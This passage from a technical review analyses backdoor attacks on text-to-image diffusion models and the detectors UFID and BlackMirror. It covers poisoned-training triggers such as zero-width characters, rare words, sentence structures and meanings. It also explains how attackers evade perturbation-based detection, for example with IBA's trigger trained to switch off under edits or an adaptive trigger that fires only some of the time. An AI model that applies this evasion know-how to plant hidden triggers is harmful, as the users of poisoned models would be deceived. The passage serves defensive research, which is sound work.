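An image involves many choices of this kind, so a perturbation has more chances to change something. If there were 100 independent choices, about 27% of perturbations would flip at least one, but most of those would flip only one and leave the rest of the image as it was.

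Two papers give more general versions of this behaviour. *MOSS* (2026), a paper on robot control, proves for smooth deterministic generators that nearby starting noise leads to the same kind of output, and that any continuous path between two kinds has to cross a boundary. *A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) limits how far apart two runs can end:

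$$|x_0 - x_0'| \le \exp\!\left(\int_0^T L(t)\,dt\right)|x - x'|$$

Here $L(t)$ is an upper limit on how fast nearby values can separate at noise level $t$. Part of it grows with the square of the distance between clusters, so it can become very large when the clusters are narrow and far apart. But it is only a limit, and in the example above the sampler reduces small differences for about 98% of starting values and magnifies them only in a thin band around 0.

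A run that starts near a boundary may also end in neither cluster. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for data drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, a deterministic sampler can get stuck on the line between the two nearest clusters. It also shows that the random draws in DDPM sampling help a run leave that line. These draws are also a perturbation, much larger than UFID's.

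### The sampler's own randomness

The calculations so far leave out the fresh noise that a DDPM sampler adds at almost every step. Pierret and Galerne solve this case too. For one pixel, their solution is approximately

$$x_0 \approx m + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,s^2 x + \xi$$

where $\xi$ is the combined effect of all the draws during sampling and has a spread of almost exactly $s$. With the usual DDPM settings, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$ is about 0.006, so the starting noise $x$ nearly drops out.

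For the clean generator with $s = 1$, shifting the starting noise by 0.01 now changes the output by about 0.00006, but two runs from the same starting noise differ by 1.13 on average because their random draws differ. For the triggered generator, the average difference between runs is 0.056, so the ratio of clean to triggered is again 20. A tester could get the same test result without the perturbation by running the same input several times.

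*CCS* (2025) distinguishes between the change that a shift in the starting noise can make to the average image over many random runs and the change it can make to the single image from a deterministic run. In the one-pixel example, the average image changes by 0.00006 and the deterministic image by 0.01. Both are much smaller than the 1.13 that comes from the sampler's draws.

The effect also holds for data with several clusters, not just a single bell curve. *On Forgetting and Stability of Score-based Generative models* (Strasman, Cardoso et al., 2026) proves that the starting point's influence on the random sampling process decays exponentially, including for such data, so runs that begin from different noise end up with nearly the same distribution of outputs.

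A trigger in the starting noise can still work with a DDPM because the training formula for triggered examples includes $\delta$ at every step, and $\delta$ fades only as $\bar\alpha_t$ approaches 1. The network receives the trigger repeatedly, and each time its estimate moves the image towards the target. TrojDiff also adds a correction to the sampler. The results on forgetting describe an ideal sampler for a single data distribution, so they don't apply to a network that an attacker has trained to respond to a trigger.

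The amount of this randomness in UFID's experiments depends on the sampler. Guan and colleagues used DDPMs for the noise-triggered attacks, and they define DDPMs with a random draw at each step. If they sampled this way without fixing the seed, their clean images would have varied even without a perturbation.

A network trained as a DDPM can also run with a deterministic sampler, so the name alone doesn't show which kind was used. But BadDiffusion performs poorly with deterministic samplers, so they would have been a strange choice for that attack. The clean images also differed clearly in Guan and colleagues' similarity graphs for CIFAR-10. A 1% shift would rarely cause such differences in the deterministic examples above, whereas random draws would cause them every time.

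Five images of a boat on a lake will also differ when all five prompts are identical, unless the tester fixes the seed. Guan and colleagues describe the appended phrases as a way to increase the difference in diversity between clean and triggered images, which implies that they expected some difference without the phrases.

A tester could measure what the perturbation contributes by generating five images from each unmodified input, with different random draws, and computing the AUROC from those. If this AUROC matched the one with perturbation, the perturbation would be unnecessary for that backdoor. Guan and colleagues don't report this control.

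UFID computes its threshold from different inputs but its score from versions of one input. This mismatch matters less if the random draws during sampling do account for most of the clean variation. When a DDPM forgets its starting noise, images from one clean input vary about as much as images from different inputs, so the comparison is fair once the score and threshold use the same scale, but the mismatch remains for prompts.

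The random draws at some steps affect the result more than those at others. *Stochastic Diversity Windows* (2026) measures this for diffusion models that plan robot movements, then keeps steps random where the randomness has the most effect and makes most of the others deterministic. A tester who switches to a partly deterministic sampler might therefore lose much of the variation in clean images or hardly any, depending on which steps remain random.

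### The proof behind UFID

Guan and colleagues support their method with a lemma, a theorem and a corollary. According to the lemma, if the starting noise has variance $\rho^2$ instead of 1, the variance of the generated images is divided by $\rho^2$. More varied noise would then produce less varied images, which is a strange basis for a test that expects perturbation to make clean images differ.

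The proof covers only the case where the data are Gaussian, and for that case Pierret and Galerne's exact solutions give different answers. With $s = 1$ and $\rho^2 = 2$:

| | Variance of the outputs |
|---|---|
| UFID's lemma | 0.5 |
| Exact solution, deterministic sampler | 2 |
| Exact solution, random sampler | 1.00004 |

Under deterministic sampling, the wider noise doubles the variance. Under random sampling it changes almost nothing, because the process forgets the starting noise.

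The proof mistakenly treats the random draws at each step as the only source of variance in the images. It uses a hypothetical second model, trained to turn the wider noise into the same images. This model adds $\rho^2$ times as much random variance at each step as the original does, so according to the proof, its images must have $\rho^2$ times the variance. By the same reasoning, a deterministic sampler, which makes no such draws, could produce only one image. The proof also assumes that the original network estimates noise correctly in inputs that vary more than those in its training.

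The theorem then compares clean and triggered images. Let $\sigma_c$ be the variance of clean images and $\sigma_b$ the variance of triggered ones. The theorem assumes that

$$\sigma_c \ge \sigma_b + \rho^2$$

and concludes that, after perturbation, the clean variance is still larger by at least 1. The conclusion follows from dividing both sides by $\rho^2$, as the lemma prescribes. If the variances were 5 and 1 and $\rho^2$ were 2, they would become 2.5 and 0.5, and the difference would shrink from 4 to 2. The theorem assumes the difference that the test needs and then makes it smaller. If it were correct, it would be an argument against perturbing the input.

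The value of $\rho^2$ doesn't match the method either. The proof sets it to 2, the variance after adding a second noise sample at full weight. UFID's algorithm adds noise with a weight of 0.01, which gives a variance of $1 + 0.01^2 = 1.0001$. (The main text writes $1 + \alpha$, or 1.01, because it doesn't square the weight.) At 1.0001, even the effect the lemma claims would be a change of 0.01%.

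The assumed margin is also impossible at the usual pixel scale. DDPM code normally scales pixel values to between −1 and 1, and values in that range can't have a variance above 1. Since $\rho^2$ is greater than 1, clean images can never meet the condition. They could at a different scale, but whether clean images vary more than triggered ones shouldn't depend on the units.

The corollary is sounder. It takes two independent clean images and two independent triggered ones, and states that the clean pair is further apart on average. If $N$ is the number of pixel values in an image, the expected difference between the two distances is at least

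$$\frac{N(\sigma_c - \sigma_b) - \sigma_b}{\sqrt{N+1}}$$

Here $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_b$ must be standard deviations, although the lemma treats them as variances. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values. With $\sigma_c = 1$ and $\sigma_b = 0.05$, the formula guarantees an average difference of at least about 53, and the true average is about 74. For images of this size, the average difference is positive whenever $\sigma_c$ is even slightly larger than $\sigma_b$, so showing this requires neither the lemma nor the theorem's margin.

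However, the corollary applies to independent images, whereas UFID compares images generated from perturbed copies of one input. With a deterministic sampler, these two cases give very different results. In the one-pixel example, the clean outputs differ by 1.13 on average if they are independent, but by only 0.01 after the shift. With a random sampler, the copies give nearly independent images because of the sampler's random draws rather than the perturbation. The corollary therefore describes UFID's DDPM experiments reasonably well.

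The theory shows that two independent triggered images will be closer together on average than two clean ones if triggered images vary less to begin with. Guan and colleagues state separately, as a practical assumption, that triggered images are more alike than clean ones. The proof does not support that assumption, so the support has to come from experiments on particular backdoors. The proof does not support premise 3 either, because the corollary averages over all clean images, and the average distance between them can be high even if some clean inputs produce nearly the same picture every time.

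## What counts as a stable output

The formula $f(\delta + u) \approx c$ describes a backdoor that produces the same whole image whenever the trigger $\delta$ is present. A partial backdoor meets a weaker condition:

$$g(f(\delta + u)) \approx c \quad \text{for nearly every ordinary } u$$

Here $g$ reduces the image to one feature, such as whether it contains a cat. The feature recurs while the rest of the image varies with the surrounding input $u$. UFID's score compares whole images, so it can miss a feature that recurs every time.

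### A dog that becomes a cat

One version of BadT2I turns dogs into cats. To train it, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, took 250 captioned pictures of cats, changed "cat" to "dog" in the captions and added the trigger, an invisible character called a zero-width space. A frozen copy of the clean network received the original captions. Training then reduced the average difference between the two networks' noise estimates:

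$$\big\|\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\text{trigger + dog caption}) - \hat\epsilon(z_t,\,t,\,\text{cat caption})\,\big\|^2$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy picture in compressed form, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network under attack and $\hat\epsilon$ is the frozen copy. If training succeeded perfectly, "a dog sits in an umbrella" with the trigger would give exactly the image that the clean model makes from "a cat sits in an umbrella" and the same starting noise.

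The triggered images therefore vary as much as clean pictures of cats do. UFID would compare that variation with the variation among clean pictures of dogs, and there is no reason to expect much difference. Lin and colleagues describe most partial backdoors similarly, as teaching the model to treat a triggered prompt like a different one, with an object replaced or a style added.

But a tester who looks only for cats gets a much clearer result. Zhai, Pu and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the substitution and measured a success rate of 65.8%. Suppose the substitution works independently at that rate in each of five images, and that a clean model draws a cat for a dog prompt 2% of the time. At least three of the five images then contain a cat 78% of the time with the trigger and less than 0.01% without it.

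When Zhai, Pu and colleagues replaced "dog" with "puppy", a word that the backdoor training had not used, the model still made the substitution and drew a kitten.

The recurring feature can be an object, a patch or a style. BadT2I's patch version pastes a small picture into the upper left corner, covering a sixteenth of the image. A tester who knew this could compare only that corner and find nearly the same pixels each time. A style such as "oil painting" affects the whole image, but the prompt still determines the content. A defender facing an unknown backdoor doesn't know which of these features to check.

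### Whole-image similarity on partial backdoors

As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, UFID's score can't effectively separate BadT2I's outputs from clean ones. Measurements by Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, show how small the difference in similarity is. They computed the average similarity of the images that UFID generates from perturbed copies of a prompt:

| Backdoor | Benign prompts | Triggered prompts | Difference |
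|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 0.8167 | 0.9446 | 0.128 |
| Rickrolling, target prompt | 0.7989 | 0.9308 | 0.132 |
| BadT2I, dog to cat | 0.7484 | 0.7569 | 0.009 |
| BadT2I, patch | 0.7484 | 0.7667 | 0.018 |
| BadT2I, black-and-white style | 0.7484 | 0.7643 | 0.016 |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white style | 0.7989 | 0.8063 | 0.007 |

Two of these values are above 0.83, the highest score that UFID's published formula allows with four variants, so they are presumably plain mean similarities.

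The detection results show how much the scores of individual prompts overlap, which averages alone don't show. At the threshold Li and colleagues used, UFID flagged 76% of the triggered dog-to-cat prompts but also 52% of the benign ones.

Although Rickrolling's target-prompt attack is not a fixed-image backdoor, its difference is as large as VillanDiffusion's. Its images are probably different pictures of much the same scene. An encoder that compares content will rate them as similar, but a pixel comparison might not. Whether an output counts as stable therefore depends on how the tester measures similarity.

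The difference for Rickrolling's black-and-white style is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.87 that Guan and colleagues reported for the same target. Their prompts covered only faces or Pokémon, and colour may account for more of the difference between pictures when their subjects are similar than when the scenes vary.

In Guan and colleagues' test with TrojDiff, mixing clean images into the target made detection harder but soon made the attack fail. They measured success by how closely the output matched one picture, so any added variety lowered the score. This trade-off doesn't apply to BadT2I, whose attacker wants the image's setting to follow the prompt, so varied outputs don't weaken the attack.

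### Comparing the image with the prompt

To detect BadT2I, Guan and colleagues added a second term to UFID's score. A triggered prompt that mentions a motorbike gives a picture of a bike, so the picture should match the prompt less well than a clean picture would. CLIP can encode both texts and images, which makes it possible to measure the match:

$$\text{Corre}(x, y) = -\big\langle \text{CLIP}(y),\ \text{CLIP}(x)\big\rangle$$

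Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the image, and the angle brackets denote the inner product of their vectors. The minus sign makes a poor match score higher. The final score is the sum of this value and UFID's graph density, after the density is multiplied by $|\mathbb{M}|-1$. The multiplication is meant to put both terms on the same scale.

With 100 prompts for each version of BadT2I, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.90 for the patch, 0.94 for the replaced object and 0.86 for the style. Guan and colleagues don't report how well the correspondence term works on its own.

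Li and colleagues tested that term by itself, as a simple baseline, and found that it did not separate most partial backdoors from clean outputs. These are their average similarities between prompt and image:

| Backdoor | Benign prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 0.2920 | 0.1979 |
| Rickrolling, target prompt | 0.3183 | 0.2506 |
| Personalization, dog to cat | 0.3158 | 0.2129 |
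| EvilEdit, dog to cat | 0.3167 | 0.2768 |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white style | 0.3199 | 0.2917 |
| BadT2I, dog to cat | 0.3206 | 0.3046 |
| BadT2I, black-and-white style | 0.3206 | 0.3190 |
| BadT2I, patch | 0.3206 | 0.3203 |

The match between prompt and picture drops sharply for Personalization, so the term helps with some partial backdoors. The match hardly changes for BadT2I's patch and style backdoors. A prompt about a dog in the snow still describes the picture well if the picture is black and white or has a small landscape in the corner.

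These averages also suggest that the correspondence term has little weight in the combined score. With four variants, the graph density term equals 2.5 times the mean similarity of the images. BadT2I's patch trigger would raise the density term by 0.046 and the correspondence term by 0.0003. The cat trigger would raise them by 0.021 and 0.016.

The two groups' results are difficult to compare because Guan and colleagues report an AUROC, whereas Li and colleagues report accuracy at a single threshold. But one threshold is enough to calculate an upper limit on the AUROC. For dog to cat, the baseline missed 44% of triggered prompts and flagged 44% of benign ones. Every missed prompt ranks below every flagged benign prompt, so at least 0.44 × 0.44, or 19%, of the pairs are in the wrong order, and the AUROC can't exceed 0.81. The same calculation for the other BadT2I targets gives:

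| BadT2I target | Triggered prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Highest possible AUROC, correspondence alone | AUROC of the combined score, by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to cat | 56% | 44% | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Motorbike to bike | 16% | 4% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Patch, landscape | 44% | 50% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Patch, letter M | 48% | 44% | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Black-and-white style | 32% | 36% | 0.76 | 0.86 |
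| Oil-painting style | 40% | 48% | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The results are compatible for motorbike to bike, Guan and colleagues' example. For the other targets, either the graph density term contributed a lot in their test or the set-ups differed in some way that matters. A large contribution from graph density would be odd, since they introduced the second term because graph density failed. Both groups had a language model write the prompts. Li and colleagues asked for prompts in the style of Flickr photo captions and used Stable Diffusion v1.5. They also counted a triggered prompt as benign if the attack failed on it, which should have made the baseline look better. An AUROC for each term on the same prompts would show which explanation is right.

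### Finding the change that recurs

Li and colleagues' detector, BlackMirror, first lists the differences between a prompt and its image, then checks which of them persist when the prompt changes. It needs only black-box access to the image generator, but the defender has to run a language model and a vision-language model (which answers questions about images). The researchers used Qwen-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

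The language model lists the objects in the prompt. The vision-language model lists the objects in the image $K$ times, giving the sets $O_1, \dots, O_K$, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists:

$$O_{\text{image}} = \Big\{\, o : \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[o \in O_k] \ge \lceil K/2 \rceil \Big\}$$

The published settings return five lists, so an object has to appear in at least three of them. This removes background details that the model lists only occasionally.

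BlackMirror then compares the two sets of objects. The language model decides whether two names mean the same thing, so that "road" and "street" would not count as a difference. The comparison gives three sets:

$$
\begin{aligned}
O_{\text{safe}} &= O_{\text{prompt}} \cap O_{\text{image}} \\
O_{\text{new}} &= O_{\text{image}} \setminus O_{\text{safe}} \\
O_{\text{lost}} &= O_{\text{prompt}} \setminus O_{\text{safe}}
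\end{aligned}
$$

In an example from the supplement to *BlackMirror*, the prompt is "a dog sits in an opened umbrella on the road", and the image shows a cat, an umbrella, a road and a tree. The umbrella and the road are safe, the cat and the tree are new, and the dog is lost.

The tree is harmless, since image generators often add things the prompt didn't mention. To tell it apart from the cat, BlackMirror randomly removes safe objects from the prompt and generates $N$ new images, five by default. One version of the prompt might leave out the umbrella and another the road. The dog stays in the prompt because the model failed to draw it, and the trigger should stay too.

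The vision-language model then answers a question such as "Does this image contain a cat?" for each new image. Its confidence in "yes" comes from the raw scores, $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$, that it gives to the two possible answers:

$$s_i(o) = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

A new object's stability score is its average confidence of being present, and a lost object's is its average confidence of being absent:

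$$s_{\text{new}}(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(o), \qquad s_{\text{lost}}(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(1 - s_i(o)\big)$$

The final score is the highest of these averages. BlackMirror flags the prompt if it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, set to 0.999. With made-up confidences for the umbrella prompt:

| Difference | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
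| Cat present | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 0.9995 | 0.9997 |
| Tree present | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.416 |
| Dog absent | 0.9990 | 0.9970 | 0.9995 | 0.9985 | 0.9980 | 0.9984 |

The final score is 0.9997, so BlackMirror flags the prompt. It also reports the cat as the reason, which a similarity score can't do.

Patches and styles have separate checks on the same images. For patches, the vision-language model checks whether any region looks pasted in, and the language model checks whether the prompt mentions a patch, logo or watermark. For styles, the vision-language model classifies the style as one of six options or "none". A patch or style that the prompt doesn't mention counts as a difference, and the vision-language model then checks the new images for it. These checks require only that "yes" outweigh "no", not a confidence of 0.999. BlackMirror flags a prompt if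 any of the three checks flags it.

### Detection results

Li and colleagues tested eight versions of five attacks, each with two targets. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that BlackMirror flagged.

| Attack | First and second target | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, object | Dog to cat; motorbike to bike | 91%, 52% | 14%, 20% |
| EvilEdit | Cat to zebra; dog to cat | 86%, 90% | 10%, 10% |
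| Personalization | Dog to cat; backpack to clock | 96%, 90% | 0%, 13% |
| Rickrolling, target prompt | Dog to cat; dog to bird | 100%, 100% | 4%, 4% |
| VillanDiffusion | Two fixed images | 100%, 96% | 28%, 8% |
| BadT2I, patch | Landscape; letter M | 96%, 100% | 16%, 24% |
| Rickrolling, style | Black and white; pixel art | 100%, 100% | 20%, 4% |
| BadT2I, style | Black and white; oil painting | 96%, 92% | 28%, 4% |

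(The paper prints the first recall as 90.01%, apparently a misprint for 90.91%.)

BlackMirror detected partial backdoors about as well as those that produce fixed images, except for the one that changes a motorbike to a bike. On the first set of targets, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89%, compared with 72% for UFID. Its average false-positive rate was 15%, compared with 49% for UFID. In their conference abstract, Li and colleagues report these differences as over 15% better detection and over 30% fewer false positives, meaning percentage points.

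Some of that advantage may come from UFID's threshold, which the usual calibration probably sets too low for prompts. In the VillanDiffusion tests, UFID flagged none of the benign prompts with one target image and 66% with the other. The target shouldn't affect benign prompts that much, so the threshold, the prompts or the trained model probably differed. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so reporting it for both methods would have allowed a comparison of the scores themselves.

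The tests also seem to be small. Li and colleagues describe 200 prompts for each target, but BlackMirror's percentages all fit whole numbers out of 50. For BadT2I's dog-to-cat attack, the percentages fit 20 of 22 triggered prompts and 4 of 28 benign ones. If the test had 28 benign prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate would be about 4% to 33%. The paper's text puts false-positive rates on object replacement below 5%, but at least one rate in the table is higher.

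The uneven 22-to-28 split probably comes from the labelling. Li and colleagues asked the vision-language model whether each triggered image contained the target, and relabelled the prompt as benign if it didn't. Recall therefore leaves out triggers that failed on the first image. If such a trigger worked on the later images and BlackMirror flagged the prompt, the detection would count as a false positive.

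This labelling may also explain the poor result for motorbike to bike. All 25 triggered prompts seem to have passed the check, although Zhai, Pu and colleagues measured a success rate of 73% for this substitution. A model could reasonably output "yes" when asked whether a picture of a motorbike contains a bike. BlackMirror's own comparison has the same problem, because its instructions treat two names as equivalent if one object is a typical example of the other. If the language model classifies a motorbike as a kind of bike, BlackMirror has no difference to verify.

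### How much each step contributes

Most of BlackMirror's accuracy on benign prompts comes from generating new images. When Li and colleagues skipped this step and flagged every difference between prompt and image, the average false-positive rate rose from 15% to 93%, and it was 100% for seven of the eight attacks. Nearly every clean image contained something the prompt didn't mention or lacked something it did mention, so a single mismatch is almost no evidence of a backdoor.

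Using five new images instead of one lowered the false-positive rate from 56% to 28% for VillanDiffusion and from 25% to 14% for BadT2I's cats, but made no difference for Rickrolling's black-and-white style. The vote over five lists reduced false positives by about 5 percentage points on object replacement and saved about 4 seconds per prompt because fewer differences needed checking.

Asking the vision-language model directly, without the BlackMirror procedure, gave an average F1 score of 69%. So BlackMirror's gain over simpler methods doesn't come only from using a capable model.

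The threshold is strict. Five confidences can average more than 0.999 only if each is above 0.995, so a single image without the change rules that change out. A recall of 91% for BadT2I's cats means that the substitution worked in nearly every new image for most of the prompts, although its original success rate was 65.8%. The test prompts were short sentences, mostly about one animal, and removing objects made them even shorter, which may have helped the trigger. Some flagged prompts may also have scored high because an unrelated object happened to recur.

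Recall is also sensitive to small changes in the threshold. At 0.9999, recall dropped to 50% for BadT2I's cats, with no reduction in false positives. Li and colleagues chose 0.999 using results on these attacks. Another vision-language model may be more or less confident in its answers, so a defender who uses one should reset the threshold, but would have only clean prompts to do it with.

The additional questions add little to the running time, most of which is spent generating images. On two RTX 3090 graphics cards, BlackMirror took 25.5 seconds per prompt and UFID took 24.0. Each prompt had about three differences to verify on average.

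### Changes that BlackMirror can miss

The style check covers only oil painting, watercolour, sketch, black-and-white, cyberpunk and pixel art. The tests use only styles on this list. Lin and colleagues give Picasso's style as an example of what an attacker might add, and the vision-language model would have to classify that as one of the six styles or as "none". A defender could lengthen the list but can't anticipate every style.

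Lin and colleagues also propose a backdoor that adds an object and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. In principle BlackMirror should detect it, since the object would appear in $O_{\text{new}}$, but Li and colleagues didn't test this type.

Removing safe objects from a prompt can also remove the trigger. In one Rickrolling prompt, "A dog sitting in a canôe on a lake", the trigger is the accented letter. If the backdoor only changes the style, the model still draws the canoe, so BlackMirror may treat "canôe" as safe and delete it. The style would then return to normal in those images and look like a chance variation. This evidently did little harm in the tests, where recall for Rickrolling's styles was 100%. Perhaps most prompts had the letter in a word that didn't name a safe object, or the random removal often left it in place.

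Li and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows how BlackMirror works. Such an attacker could train a trigger that works only some of the time. If it turned the dog into a cat in 80% of images, independently each time, all five new images would show the change only 33% of the time. The attack would fail on one image in five, a much smaller loss than UFID's adaptive attacker accepted in exchange for varied targets. A defender could lower the threshold to 0.5, but at that setting BlackMirror flagged 28% to 50% of benign prompts in the object-replacement tests.

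## What counts as a small perturbation

If a tester doesn't know where the trigger is, any perturbation can break it by accident, as BlackMirror does when it deletes "canôe". A useful perturbation has to meet two conditions:

1. It leaves the trigger working.
2. It changes the surrounding input enough for a clean output to vary.

If a perturbation fails the first condition, a triggered input looks clean. If it fails the second, a clean input looks triggered.

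Breaking the trigger only some of the time is already costly. Suppose each variant of a triggered prompt keeps the trigger working with probability $q$, two images of the target have a similarity of 0.95, and any other two images have 0.60. UFID compares the original image with four variants, so four pairs include the original and six don't. If the trigger always works in the original prompt, the expected mean similarity is

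$$0.60 + 0.35 \times \frac{4q + 6q^2}{10}$$

This gives 0.95 for $q = 1$, 0.72 for $q = 0.5$ and 0.66 for $q = 0.3$. So a perturbation that breaks the trigger only half the time reduces the difference between triggered and clean inputs by about two thirds.

### When the edit hits the trigger

Take a VillanDiffusion backdoor that produces one picture of a cat whenever the prompt contains "mignneko":

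| Prompt | Change | Expected image |
|---|---|---|
| a boat on a lake mignneko | None | The cat picture |
| a tram in a street mignneko | Other words replaced | The same cat picture |
| a boat on a lake mignneko Iron Man | Phrase appended | The same cat picture |
| a boat on a lake mignnko | One letter of the trigger deleted | A boat on a lake |

The last edit is the smallest and has the largest effect. A one-letter typo in a clean prompt, such as "a boat on a lakke", would probably still give a boat on a lake. The triggered input is therefore the unstable one, which is the opposite of the expected result.

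In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) backdoored Stable Diffusion so that "beautiful car" produced a Chow Chow, a breed of dog. When they misspelled the trigger as "beautful car", the model drew a car.

A detector can look for this jump. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of defences that reword a prompt and infer an attack if its effect weakens. NaviT2I masks one token at a time to find the one with an outsized influence.

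Random edits mix the two effects. If a tester replaces one randomly chosen word of "a boat on a lake mignneko", the edit changes the trigger one time in six. The chance that four such variants all leave the trigger intact is 48%. For a two-word trigger in a six-word prompt, it is 20%.

### Characters and meaning

Counting changed characters is a poor way to measure a perturbation. Appending "Iron Man" to "a boat on a lake, oil painting" adds only nine characters to a 30-character prompt but can put a new figure in the picture. Rewriting the prompt as "a small vessel on calm water, done in oils" changes most of the characters but leaves the requested image much the same.

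| Perturbation | Does the trigger keep working? | Does a clean image vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with a weight of 0.01 | Yes | Hardly, apart from the sampler's own randomness |
| Appended phrase | Usually, if it is a character or word. Often not, if it is a sentence structure | Yes, sometimes with a new subject |
| Removal of an object the model drew correctly | Usually, unless the object's name contains the trigger or the object is part of it | Yes, though the rest of the scene may stay |
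| Character edit | Not if the edit hits it | Little, unless the edit makes another word |
| Synonym | Depends on how far the backdoor extends to similar words | Little |
| Full paraphrase | Unpredictable for a word, which the rewriter may copy or drop. Yes for a trigger based on meaning | Little, because the meaning stays the same |

An intact trigger may also depend on other words in the prompt. In Guan and colleagues' example of BadT2I, the invisible character has an effect only if the prompt also contains "motorbike", so deleting that word disables the trigger without altering it.

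With noise triggers, a short calculation shows how the two conditions conflict. Let the input be $\delta + \epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the trigger and $\epsilon$ is standard noise. A tester who wants a larger change than UFID's, without making the noise stronger than the model expects, can scale the input down and add fresh noise $\epsilon'$:

$$\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,(\delta + \epsilon) + \alpha\,\epsilon'$$

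The total noise still has variance 1. Its correlation with the old noise is $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$, and the trigger's strength falls by the same factor. This factor is 0.99995 at $\alpha = 0.01$ and 0.87 at $\alpha = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, each noise value changes by 0.41 on average, compared with 1.13 for fresh noise. The $\alpha = 0.5$ perturbation is much better than UFID's if the backdoor still works with the trigger at 87% strength, but a defender can't check this without the trigger.

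### Triggers longer than a word

A tester who appends a phrase assumes that the trigger is compact and stays intact when the prompt grows. This is true of Rickrolling's single letter and probably of short phrases, such as "beautiful cat" for EvilEdit and "cool car" for an attack called MasqLoRA. Both are in the test set of *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which also includes a version of BadT2I whose trigger is the whole sentence "I like this photo." Appending a phrase leaves that sentence intact, but a paraphraser could easily drop it because it describes nothing in the picture.

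Even a one-letter edit may disrupt a trigger that is a single made-up word. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) lists VillanDiffusion's trigger word as a multi-token trigger, meaning that the text encoder reads it as several pieces. Deleting one letter can change how the encoder splits the word, and so change several pieces at once.

In *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed IBA's trigger to defeat perturbation tests. The trigger is a sentence structure that is rare in real prompts: determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. An example is "This cat in the yard chased after butterfly." In one of their backdoored models, any sentence with this structure produces an image of the Eiffel Tower lit up at midnight.

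Zhang and colleagues trained the text encoder on 900 sentences with the trigger structure. They also made altered copies by swapping, adding and deleting words, and trained the encoder to treat these copies normally. The backdoor therefore switches off after exactly the kind of edit that UFID makes. UFID detected 100% of the triggered prompts when the encoder was trained without the altered copies, but only 14.5% when it was trained with them.

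Zhang and colleagues' main results give 0.75% for UFID instead of 14.5%, and they don't explain the difference. The two results probably come from the same models, because the figures for the other detectors are the same in both places. UFID also flagged 15.4% of prompts to an unmodified Stable Diffusion, so on either figure it was no more likely to flag a triggered prompt than a clean one.

A tester who suspected this structure could instead replace every word while keeping the order of word types. "My phone on the table buzzed after message" has the same structure as the cat sentence. The attack worked on 97.5% of test sentences that the encoder had not seen in training, so the trigger still works when every word changes. A clean model would draw a phone instead of a cat, so this perturbation meets both conditions. But replacing every word would remove a trigger like "mignneko", while appending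 a phrase would keep it. No single edit suits both kinds of trigger, and a service that screens unknown prompts doesn't know which edit to use.

### When the whole prompt is the trigger

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, go further with SemBD, an attack whose trigger is a meaning, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, in any wording. They edited the matrices that bring text into cross-attention so that 11 wordings of the scene led to the target. They also trained the model to respond to fragments of those wordings as the clean model does.

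The backdoor worked on all 100 new wordings that GPT-5 wrote for the test. It mostly failed when part of the meaning was missing:

| Missing part | Backdoor still works, Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Backdoor still works, Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two of these | 0.0% | 2.0% |

A full paraphrase looks like a large perturbation but leaves this trigger working, while deleting "in the garden" usually breaks it. Removing objects, as BlackMirror does, would be risky here because every object may be part of the trigger.

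A simple inequality helps to explain why paraphrases work. Cross-attention multiplies the text encoder's output $T(y)$ for a prompt $y$ by a matrix $W$. For two prompts $y$ and $y'$,

$$\|T(y)W - T(y')W\| \le \|T(y) - T(y')\|\,\|W\|$$

If the text encoder gives two prompts similar embeddings, the embeddings stay fairly close after being multiplied by $W$, unless the attacker's edit made $W$ very large. A backdoor in $W$ therefore tends to affect all the prompts in a neighbourhood.

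The same inequality applies to a clean model, which makes testing harder. A rewording small enough to stay close to a trigger defined by meaning is also too small to change a clean model's image much. When the whole prompt is the trigger, the tester can vary only the starting noise without changing the trigger.

UFID flagged 20% of SemBD's triggered prompts and 19% of benign ones. Either the phrase UFID appends moved the prompt out of the neighbourhood where the trigger works, or the trigger still worked but the images varied because the usual SemBD target contains several subjects. A version with one subject in its target was no easier for UFID to detect (16%), which slightly favours the first explanation. Generating images from the prompts with appended phrases and counting how many contain the target would show which explanation is right.

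### Defences that break triggers on purpose

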